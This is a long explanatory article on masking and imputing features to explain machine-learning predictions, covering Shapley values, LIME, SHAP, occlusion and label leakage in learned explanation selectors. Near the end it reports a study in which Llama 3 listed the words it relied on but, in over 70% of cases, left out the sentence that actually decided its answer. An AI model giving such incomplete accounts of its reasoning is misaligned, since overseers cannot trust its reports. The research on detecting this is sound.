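# Predictions from partial inputs: hiding and filling in features to explain a model

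## Why explaining a prediction requires predictions from partial inputs

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction often gives each input a score, called an attribution. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example using a classifier trained on the Titanic's passenger list. The classifier predicts a 67% chance of survival for one passenger, compared with a baseline of 32% for passengers in general. Only being a woman raises the prediction, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly.

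Scores like these compare the model's estimate with what it would have been without a piece of information, such as the passenger's sex. The Titanic example uses a simple Naive Bayes classifier, whose formula splits into one contribution per input, so the comparison requires no extra work. Most models do not split this way. A lender who wants to know how much an applicant's income mattered needs the model's output for the same applicant without the income, but the model usually can't run with an input missing. That output has to be constructed, and the model alone doesn't determine how.

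### Hiding, filling and running

The trained model, or predictor, is f, and the case to explain is x = (x₁, …, x_d), which has d inputs. The explanation method picks a set S of visible inputs, whose actual values it may use. The other inputs are hidden, meaning that their values are known but the method withholds them from f. A mask, usually a string of ones and zeros, records which inputs are visible. An imputation routine then replaces the hidden values with stand-ins, such as a fixed number or values from other people's records, and f runs on the completed list. If the routine draws the stand-ins at random, the method repeats the imputation and prediction steps and averages the outputs.

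The result is the partial-information prediction, F(x_S). F is a different function from f because it takes the set S of visible inputs as well as their values. Only the visible values appear in the notation because F(x_S) must not change when only the hidden values change.

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant's income and savings are high (1) or low (0). 40% of applicants are high on both, and 40% are low on both. Another 10% have high income and low savings, and the remaining 10% have low income and high savings. The model approves an application (output 1) if income + savings ≥ 2, meaning both are high, and refuses it (output 0) otherwise. We want to explain why the model approves the applicant (1, 1).

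Suppose we hide this applicant's savings, keep income at 1, and have the imputation routine copy the savings value of a randomly chosen applicant, whatever that person's income. Half of all applicants have high savings (0.4 + 0.1), so f runs on (1, 1) half the time and returns 1, and runs on (1, 0) the other half and returns 0. The average is 0.5. By symmetry, hiding income instead gives the same average. With both inputs hidden, the routine copies both values from the same randomly chosen applicant, and the average is 0.4 because the model approves 40% of applicants.

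| Visible inputs | What f runs on | F |
|---|---|---|
| none | a randomly chosen applicant | 0.4 |
| income | income 1, borrowed savings | 0.5 |
| savings | borrowed income, savings 1 | 0.5 |
| income and savings | the actual applicant (1, 1) | 1 |

The two middle rows depend on the filling rule as much as on the model. Replacing every hidden value with "low" would put 0 in both.

### From the table to an explanation

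The table has four rows for two inputs and 2^d rows for d inputs, which is more than a million at d = 20. An explanation therefore has to condense the table into something a person can read.

One way to score an input is to remove it from the full file, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for income and the same for savings. Another is to add it to an empty file, which gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for either input. Income gets two scores, one five times the other, from the same model, applicant and filling rule. The scores differ because, under the approval rule, learning that income is high raises the prediction only slightly when savings are unknown, but much more when savings are known to be high.

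Removing one input at a time understates the importance of inputs that duplicate each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Masking either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so someone using this method would wrongly conclude that neither value contributed to the result.

Their remedy was to look at every subset, using a formula from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The Shapley value of input i is

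φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ F(x_{S∪{i}}) − F(x_S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of inputs that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weights look forbidding but have a simple meaning. Let the inputs become visible one after another, note how much F moves when input i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula for income shrinks to

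φ_income = ½ [F(income) − F(∅)] + ½ [F(income, savings) − F(savings)],

where F(∅) is the no-information prediction, the 0.4 in the top row. For the applicant this comes to ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3, and savings also gets 0.3. Together they make 0.6, exactly the distance from 0.4 to the approval at 1. The removal scores add up to 1.0 and the addition scores to 0.2, so neither pair accounts for that distance. (The Shapley total accounts for the model's actual output only if F equals f once every input is visible.)

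The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has this property and three others. Inputs with identical effects get identical scores, an input that never changes F gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. In the "1 OR 1" case, if all four combinations of values are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the output is 1 is ¾ with both values masked and 1 with either value known. The two values share the difference of ¼ equally, so each gets ⅛.

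The score of ⅛ is open to dispute. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to scoring rules of this family, lists a principle called counterfactuality, which says that an input's score should be positive only if removing that input from the full set lowers the result. In "1 OR 1", removing either value leaves the result unchanged, so under this principle both scores must be zero, and the total difference of ¼ goes unexplained. No scoring rule can both satisfy the principle and distribute the full difference, and the choice between the two depends on what the explanation is for.

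An explanation can also leave out scores and name a small set of inputs that suffices, such as the smallest visible set that raises F to some threshold. For the applicant, income alone or savings alone reaches a threshold of 0.5, so either is an equally good explanation. Any higher threshold requires both. A set like this is easier to understand than a list of numbers, but it doesn't show how much each input contributes.

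### Two ideas with similar names

Asking what the output would have been with less information is a counterfactual question, but in the literature "counterfactual explanation" usually means a description of the smallest change to the facts that would produce a different decision. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling a rejected borrower that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the methods that followed, adds that the change should involve few inputs, keep the input similar to real data and be within the person's power, which excludes changes such as becoming younger.

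For the applicant (1, 1), the nearest refusals are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Finding them requires no imputation, because each is a complete input on which f can run. A *hidden* income is unknown rather than low, and here it yields 0.5, whereas a low income yields 0. Searching for the smallest change serves a rejected borrower, who mostly wants to know what to change. Hiding features serves someone auditing the model, who wants to know how heavily it relies on income. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) observes that methods that search for the smallest change typically identify what has to change without measuring how much each change contributed.

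Some authors call hidden inputs "censored", a word with an older meaning in medical statistics. *Survival Analysis Part I* uses it for patients whose time to death or relapse is unknown because the study ended first, the patient lost contact, or some other event cut observation short. The statistician knows only that this time exceeds the time observed so far. When explaining a prediction, the analyst knows the hidden value, which is an input rather than an outcome, and deliberately withholds it. Not even a lower bound on that value may influence F.

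### How the idea developed

An early and still common version comes from *Random Forests* (2001), in which Breiman introduced a measure of variable importance for models built from many decision trees. He took the examples that a given tree had not trained on, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and recorded how much the error rose. Shuffling keeps the variable's overall spread of values but breaks its link to each case, so it hides one input and fills the gap with values from other records. In data on 435 members of the US Congress and their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on a single issue tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats. Breiman also found that removing a variable and adding it can give different impressions of its importance. In a diabetes data set, variable 8 ranked second by shuffling, but adding it to a model that used only variable 2 reduced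 the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two variables carried some of the same information. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) extended the shuffling measure from random forests to any prediction model.

Breiman's measure describes a model's accuracy over a whole data set. *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja, 2009) moved to explaining single predictions, taking all subsets of the inputs into account. It obtained the prediction for each subset by retraining the classifier on the visible inputs alone, which required a new model every time. The 2010 paper kept the original classifier, filled in the hidden inputs with every possible value in equal proportion, and sampled orderings of the inputs to avoid working through all the subsets.

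In image recognition, the same idea appeared as occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible.

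*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) extended hiding to any classifier with a method called LIME. LIME divides a text into words or an image into patches, hides random selections of them (greying out the patches), and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as scores for the words or patches. In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94% on held-out data. LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had no bearing on religion, a flaw that the accuracy figure alone would not have exposed.

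A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) joined the two lines of work in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, so they defined the prediction from a subset of inputs as the model's expected output given the values in that subset. SHAP values are the Shapley values of this expected output. They also proved that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen by rule of thumb. So a regression on masked inputs and an average over orderings can give the same scores.

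By then many methods hid inputs without anyone having described them as one family. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods differ in just three choices: how they remove inputs, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the effects. The behaviour can be a single prediction, as in the lending example, or the size of the model's error on one case or on a whole data set. Some of the methods above look like this in their scheme:

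| Method | How it fills the gap | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | values from other records | error over the data set | remove one input |
| Retraining (2009) | no filling; a separate model per subset | prediction | Shapley value |
| Sampling (2010) | all values equally likely | prediction | Shapley value |
| Occlusion | fixed value | prediction | remove one region |
| LIME for images | fixed value (grey) | prediction | linear fit |
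| SHAP | draws from the data | prediction | Shapley value |

Any entry in one column can be combined with any entry in another, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. When researchers disagree about two named methods, they may be disagreeing about only one column.

The same paper connects the family to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the nineteenth-century rule for finding causes by comparing two situations that are alike except for one circumstance. The connection explains why so many researchers arrived at removal independently. But the method is harder to apply to a model's inputs than to a chemical reaction. A chemist can leave an ingredient out of a flask, but an applicant always has some income, so withholding the figure means substituting another or averaging over several. Covert and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to remove a fact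 in this way. They also limit the causal claim to the model. A large score for income means that the model's output depends on income, but it doesn't show whether income makes people repay.

LIME and SHAP remain the most common explanation methods in practice, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing method. The new method fits one additional model to the predictor's recorded outputs while randomly dropping inputs, so that it can estimate the output from any subset of inputs. This avoids the 500 extra runs per explanation that SHAP needs by default. The paper compares the two methods on a diabetes model. For one patient aged 30, with a predicted probability of 0.235, both SHAP and the new method rank glucose as the most important input, but SHAP scores the patient's age as raising the probability and the new method scores it as lowering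 it. Both scores may be calculated correctly, because the methods define the effect of knowing an input differently. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that such conflicts are frequent, and agreement between two methods does not establish that either is faithful to the model.

For text, we must also decide what counts as one input. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) hides whole words, because language models split a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 into several fragments that mean little to a reader on their own. By default, it deletes the word and closes the gap. A placeholder would keep the other words in position, but that symbol did not appear in the models' pre-training data.

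## What it means to hide an input

In the lending example, a method that hides savings must give applicants (1, 1) and (1, 0) the same prediction, because they differ only in savings. Replacing each applicant's savings with those of a random applicant does this, since both then get 0.5.

Covert and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition. A function F of an input x and a set S of visible inputs hides everything outside S only if

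F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ have the same values on S.

The invariance condition requires any two inputs that agree on S, the set of visible features, to get the same output. One pair that agrees on S but gets different outputs is enough to show that a method violates it. The condition doesn't require the stand-ins for the hidden values to be sensible. Setting every hidden value to zero satisfies it, and so does drawing stand-ins from the data, provided that we compare averages over many draws.

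### Fills that depend on the hidden value

Some methods hide part of an image by blurring it, so that each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its surroundings. That average includes the pixels the method is supposed to hide. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, one in front of snow and the other in front of a dark forest. If we blur the backgrounds, one is still bright and the other still dark, and the model can respond to the difference. Blurring removes fine detail, but as Covert and colleagues point out, it doesn't remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Filling a region with its own average colour also preserves some information about the hidden pixels, while filling it with a fixed grey does not.

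LIME has a similar problem with tables. When it hides a category, it draws a replacement from the other categories, so it flips any input that has only two possible values. When savings are hidden, LIME sets them to 0 for applicant (1, 1), whom the model then refuses, and to 1 for applicant (1, 0), whom the model then approves. The visible information is the same in both cases but the outputs are opposite, so F reveals the hidden value. For numerical inputs, LIME by default divides the values into ranges and draws from a range other than the actual one. With many ranges, ruling one out reveals less, but the replacement still depends on the hidden value.

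Both techniques return f(x) when every input is visible, so checking only that case would not reveal the fault. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither fully removes the hidden inputs. LIME's rule may still be useful for finding out what would happen if the applicant's savings were different, but it doesn't show what the model would predict if they were unknown.

### What counts as one input

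We can hide units other than those the model receives. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) lists this freedom to choose a representation among the advantages of treating the model as a black box. The choice affects how much we actually hide.

Software often splits one category in a table into several columns, which we have to hide as a group to make the category unknown. In one-hot encoding, for example, an applicant's region (north, south or west) becomes three columns, with a 1 in the column for the right region and 0 in the others. If we hide only the "north" column of a northern applicant, the two visible zeros still reveal the region. The invariance condition can't detect this, because no two valid records agree on two of the columns and differ on the third.

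Single pixels are also poor units to hide. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A linear guess from one neighbour therefore accounts for about 79% (0.89²) of a pixel's variation, so hiding one pixel removes very little information. Many methods hide larger regions instead. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels in its tests on pictures of clothing. These patches are also easier for people to see than scattered dots.

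The hidden unit of text can be a token (one of the fragments into which a language model splits text), a word, or a whole sentence. A reader can often guess a word with one fragment missing. Hiding the whole word removes the other fragments too, and hiding the sentence also removes the clues around the word. Hiding larger units removes more information but makes it harder to tell which part of the text an effect comes from.

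The same problem arises when two columns nearly duplicate each other, such as annual income and monthly income. Hiding annual income satisfies the invariance condition because F doesn't use the hidden value, but multiplying monthly income by twelve recovers it. The condition covers only the hidden value itself, and the visible values may carry most of the same information. As with "1 OR 1", we would need to hide both columns to see whether income matters.

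### Masks that give the answer away

The invariance condition compares two inputs under the same set S and doesn't restrict how the method chooses S. The Shapley value uses every set, or a random sample of them, so the choice doesn't depend on x. But a method that looks for the few features that matter most for a particular x has to inspect x before choosing S, so the choice itself can carry information about x.

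Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) illustrate this with a diagnosis example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. The numbers here are invented. Half of a clinic's patients have bacterial pneumonia and the other half have a cold. A blood test is positive for 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the patients with a cold, while height and hair colour are unrelated to the illness. A selector, which is a program that chooses which inputs to show, receives the whole record. It shows the patient's height if the test is positive and their hair colour if it is negative.

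| Blood test | Input shown | Chance of pneumonia, given the value shown | Chance of pneumonia, given also which input the selector chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | height: 172 cm | 50% | 90% |
| negative | hair colour: brown | 50% | 10% |

Anyone who knows the selector's rule can correctly diagnose 90% of patients from two irrelevant facts, as many as with the blood test. Someone who doesn't know the rule may conclude that height is related to pneumonia.

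Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that such a selector can emerge from training without anyone designing it. They studied two methods, L2X and INVASE, which train a selector together with a second network that predicts the label from the visible values, with zeros in place of the hidden ones. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions from few visible inputs. For any fixed mask, the second network obeys the invariance condition, but the two networks can develop a code in which each mask stands for a class.

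The selector needs very few inputs to encode the label. With ten digits and 784 pixels, it can assign one pixel position to each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best-scoring solution shows at most one input if the inputs fully determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and training penalises each additional visible input. When the label is uncertain, other masks can encode degrees of confidence.

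In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing one pixel per image. To measure how much the pixel values contributed, the researchers trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen masks, which can't encode the label. Given the pixels L2X had selected, EVAL-X was right only 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% under the same check. On the task of recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. About half the images were in each class, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

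In a subtler leak, the selector shows inputs that do matter but omits the input that explains why they matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, an image of the heart is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show only the appropriate image, because the choice of image already reveals the troponin result. In synthetic data where one input mattered in every case because it determined which others mattered, L2X selected that input in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the data set, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

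Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend this result to what they call switch features, inputs that matter only through the range they fall in. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm days, and the predictor learns that a blank means "warm". This loses no accuracy and shows one input fewer on warm days, so the training objective favours it over showing the temperature every day.

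Ellinson and colleagues prove that a pair of networks can always omit a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, which is half the time if the feature has two equally likely ranges. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution, but in their experiments INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to what the theory would suggest.

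### Leakage without a trained selector

Rong and colleagues found that masks also carry a lot of information when no selector is trained to produce them. They scored the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image with ordinary attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which calculates scores from the model's gradients, and marked the highest-scoring ones. They then trained a new network to recognise the class from these masks alone, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Some of this accuracy is to be expected, since a mask that traces the outline of a horse shows the horse's shape.

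This information becomes a problem when researchers test an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest and retraining a classifier on what remains. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks pixels on the correct side. If we blank them out, the retrained classifier can infer the answer from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy stays high, so the marked pixels wrongly appear unimportant. Other test designs can make a method look better than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that retraining can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed inputs.

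An identity from information theory separates the mask's contribution from that of the pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x̃ the image after filling. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃).

The left side is what a classifier can learn about the class from the filled-in image. The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add once the filled-in image is known. If every hidden pixel gets the same fixed colour, the mask is easy to recover from the image, so the third term is close to zero and little offsets the mask's contribution. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network could identify such pixels almost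 without error.

### Defining a leak

Two papers from 2024 give formal definitions. Puli and colleagues call an explanation *encoding* if, once we know the visible values, learning that the selector chose exactly those inputs changes the probability of the label. In symbols, with y as the label, this means that

P(y | x_S, selector chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

for some explanations that occur with positive probability. In the pneumonia example the two sides are 90% and 50%. The label can be the true class or the model's own output, depending on whether we want to explain the data or the model.

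Oosterhuis and colleagues use the same comparison to define label leakage. They also define feature leakage, which occurs when the choice of mask changes the probabilities of the hidden values. Their example has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum.

| First input | Second input | Label | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | first input = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second input = 1 |
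| 1 | 0 | 1 | second input = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The selector hides five of the eight values, but every row still looks different from the others to the recipient, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the label and both inputs.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S. If x and x′ agree on S, the selector must be equally likely to choose S for both. This is the invariance condition applied to the choice of mask instead of the prediction.

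This requirement is demanding. Suppose a selector must show exactly one of two inputs, height or hair colour, and every combination of the two can occur. Its probability of showing height may depend only on height, and its probability of showing hair colour only on hair colour. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination, so each must be the same for all patients. The selector therefore can't tailor the explanation to the individual.

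### What the remedies secure

REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues, trains the predictor on random masks so that it can't learn a code from the selector. This stops the crudest kind of leak. EVAL-X classified the digits with 86.7% accuracy from the pixels that REAL-X selected. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

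But REAL-X's selector still chooses after receiving the whole input. Puli and colleagues show why this matters with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector that may show only one coin does best to show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so it never shows c. If the choice of coin carried no information, the shown coin would match the label 70% of the time, because it would be the relevant coin only half the time (½ × 90% + ½ × 50%). It actually matches 90% of the time, because the selector always picks the relevant coin. The difference comes from information about c that the choice reveals. EVAL-X gives this selector a better score than one that always shows c, which doesn't help predict the label on its own.

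REAL-X learned this pattern when Puli and colleagues limited it to a single input. It followed the pattern for at least 80% of the inputs in a simulation, and for every image in a test with pictures of cats and dogs. Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. In their tests, it identified the switch feature every time, but it was free to choose how many inputs to show. Passing that test doesn't show that a method avoids leakage in general.

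EVAL-X can also give high scores to explanations designed to leak. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) encoded predictions about movie reviews by selecting tokens statistically associated with the intended label. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from ten tokens per review. A word such as "terrible" suggests a bad review even if it described the reviewer's day and the selector picked it only as a signal.

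Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is proportional to the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values. They prove that with a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores lower than every non-encoding one. STRIPE-X detects encoding but doesn't prevent it. It also relies on estimated probabilities, so if the estimates are poor, a heavy penalty can give a non-encoding explanation a low score.

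They used it to check explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review gave one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the movie, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The researchers asked the model to predict the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the closing sentence that determined which one applied. The explanations scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the limit for explanations that don't encode.

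Another approach is to make the hidden pixels much harder to spot. Rong and colleagues fill each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are hidden too, they solve for all of them together. Unlike blurring, this uses only visible pixels, so it satisfies the invariance condition. Making the hidden pixels harder to spot also made tests of attribution methods more consistent. They ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a fixed fill colour (a correlation of −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the new fill.

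Ellinson and colleagues propose Hide&Seek, a method that replaces hidden values with random draws from the data. In the typical run, it identified the switch feature in every case. They argue that leakage would be impossible if the draws came from the distribution of the hidden inputs given the visible ones. But they treat the set of hidden inputs as fixed in this argument, while the selector chooses that set based on the data.

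Suppose half of all days at the café are warm, and the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, replacing it with that of a random day. The predictor then receives a cold reading on every cold day and on half the warm ones. Some information still leaks, because a warm reading can only come from a warm day, which would not be so if the selector ignored the weather when deciding what to hide. But the code is much less useful than before. The predictor can't distinguish half the warm days from cold ones, so training favors showing the temperature. The replacement conceals what was hidden only from the model that receives the filled-in values, since a person reading the explanation sees the mask itself.

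Oosterhuis and colleagues restrict the selector instead. Their method, SUWR, starts with everything hidden and reveals inputs in steps. Each decision uses only the values already visible, and revealed inputs stay visible. They prove that this rules out both label and feature leakage. In the clinic, every patient's explanation would have to start with the same input, such as the blood test, and only the later choices could depend on the result.

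A test on a problem with ten binary inputs compared the accuracy of SUWR and other methods with the highest accuracy possible without leakage, calculated for a given number of visible inputs. SUWR stayed within that limit, but L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it, which proves that they leak. Guaranteeing no leakage takes more computation, because SUWR's selector has to run again at every step. For the pictures of clothing, revealing nine pixels at a time kept the number of steps down.

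## Ways to fill in hidden inputs

The invariance condition allows many ways to fill in the hidden values. In the lending example, the prediction based on income alone can be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, depending on which one is used. The table lists the common imputation methods. H is the set of hidden inputs, f(x_S, z) is the predictor's output when z replaces the hidden values, X is a randomly chosen record from the data, and E[·] is the average over such records.

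| Routine | F(x_S) | Question it answers: what is the output... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero fill | f(x_S, 0) | if every hidden input is zero? |
| Other baseline r | f(x_S, r_H) | if the hidden inputs have the values in record r? |
| Mean fill | f(x_S, E[X_H]) | if each hidden input has its average value? |
| Uniform draws | average of f(x_S, U_H), with every possible value equally likely | on average, if we know only the range of each hidden input? |
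| Independent columns | average of f(x_S, Z_H), with each Z_i from its own column | on average, if the hidden inputs vary as in the data but separately? |
| Whole rows (marginal) | E[f(x_S, X_H)] | on average, if the hidden values come from a random person? |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | on average, among people with the same visible values? |
| One generated sample | f(x_S, x̃_H) | for one plausible completion? |

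*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) uses the term "single-value removal" for filling in a fixed value and "distributional removal" for averaging over draws. Both are widely used. According to Covert and colleagues, several image methods use zeros, while Quantitative Input Influence, an early method for auditing automated decisions, draws each column separately. The SHAP software copies whole rows by default, although the definition of SHAP values uses conditional draws. FIDO-CA, an image method, fills in the hidden region with a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) and runs f on the result.

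### The approval example under each routine

Suppose only the applicant's income is visible, and it is high. Zero fill completes the record as (1, 0), which the model refuses. Mean fill completes it as (1, 0.5), because half of all applicants have high savings. The sum, 1.5, is below 2, so the model refuses this record too.

Every routine that draws savings without regard to income gives 0.5. Conditional imputation draws only from applicants with high income, who make up 50% of all applicants. Since 40% of all applicants have both high income and high savings, 0.4/0.5 = 80% of high-income applicants have high savings, and F is 0.8. A single conditional draw returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

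When every input is hidden, copying whole rows again gives 0.4. Drawing each column independently gives ½ × ½ = 0.25, because it pairs one person's income with another's savings and so ignores that high earners are likely to have savings. Conditional imputation has nothing to condition on, so it also gives 0.4.

| Routine | Nothing visible | Income visible | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
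| Zero fill | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean fill | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform draws | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Independent columns | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Whole rows | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| One conditional draw | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | varies with the draws |

Whole rows and conditional draws give different predictions from income alone but the same Shapley value. Income and savings are interchangeable in this example, so each gets half of 1 − F(∅) and the middle column cancels out. Other scores can differ between the two methods. For example, removing income from the full file lowers the prediction by 0.5 with whole rows but only 0.2 with conditional draws.

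The Shapley values also diverge once the inputs differ in how common their values are. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. In their invented data, 90% of applicants are male, half are good lifters, and every good lifter is male. A man who lifts well gets these scores:

| Routine | Being male | Lifting well |
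|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Independent columns | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Whole rows | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The model treats its two inputs identically, but only uniform draws give them equal scores. The other routines give being male a low score because most applicants are male, so learning that an applicant is male changes the prediction little. Merrick and Taly consider this a fault, and it certainly would be for someone checking the model for sex discrimination, who could wrongly conclude that sex hardly matters. But lifting is a reasonable answer to the question of why this man stands out among the applicants.

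Uniform draws also have a weakness, which Merrick and Taly found in a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000. They explained a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person who had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw from the full range of capital gains almost never lands on exactly zero, so nearly every stand-in had some. This raised the no-information prediction to 0.82, compared with 0.24 for whole rows. Capital gains then received a score of −0.79 instead of −0.03 and made up almost the entire explanation, even though having none is common.

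### The average input and the average prediction

Mean fill runs the model once for each set of visible inputs, while marginal imputation may take hundreds of runs, but the two can give different results. Here, mean fill uses f(1, 0.5), the prediction for an imaginary applicant with average savings, while marginal imputation averages f(1, 0) and f(1, 1), the predictions for actual levels of savings. Mean fill gives 0 and marginal imputation gives 0.5 because the approval rule has a threshold, and savings of 0.5 fall on the same side of it as no savings.

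Mean fill also depends on how the model handles values that never occur. A model that multiplies income by savings makes the same decision as the lender's model for every possible applicant. But at (1, 0.5) it returns 0.5, while the lender's model returns 0, so the two models get different explanations under mean fill. Averaging over actual values gives them the same explanation.

The gap disappears if the model is linear, meaning f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

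E[f(x_S, X_H)] = β₀ + Σ_{i in S} β_i x_i + Σ_{i in H} β_i E[X_i] = f(x_S, E[X_H]).

With conditional imputation, the last sum contains the average of each hidden input among records with the same visible values. That equals E[X_i] if the inputs are independent, because the visible values then carry no information about the hidden ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use both assumptions to prove that the Shapley value is

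φ_i = β_i (x_i − E[X_i]).

Making input i visible replaces its average with its actual value. In a linear model, this changes the prediction by the same amount no matter which other inputs are visible, so input i gets the same score in every ordering of the inputs.

If the model is linear, mean fill and whole rows give the same average prediction, but conditional draws can give a different one. Suppose the lender used the score ½ income + ½ savings. With only a high income visible, mean fill and whole rows both give 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Conditional draws give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 on average, because average savings among high earners are 0.8.

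Lundberg and Lee present mean fill as the result of two successive approximations. The first assumes that the inputs are independent and replaces conditional draws with marginal ones. The second assumes that the model is linear and replaces the average prediction with the prediction at the average input. The lender's approval rule violates both assumptions. When only income is known, the first approximation changes the prediction from 0.8 to 0.5, and the second changes it to 0.

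Mean fill is also hard to interpret for categories. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the mean of a gender column describes someone half female and half male, a value that no record contains. The problem is worse for categories without a natural order, such as regions, because their average depends on arbitrary code numbers.

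### One stand-in or many

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) borrows two terms from research on missing data. Single imputation follows a fixed rule, such as zero fill, and always produces the same stand-in. Multiple imputation draws stand-ins at random, and the paper's method averages the resulting predictions. Using just one draw from a generative model has the drawbacks of both because the stand-in is random and there are no other predictions to average. Two applicants with the same visible income can therefore get opposite predictions by chance.

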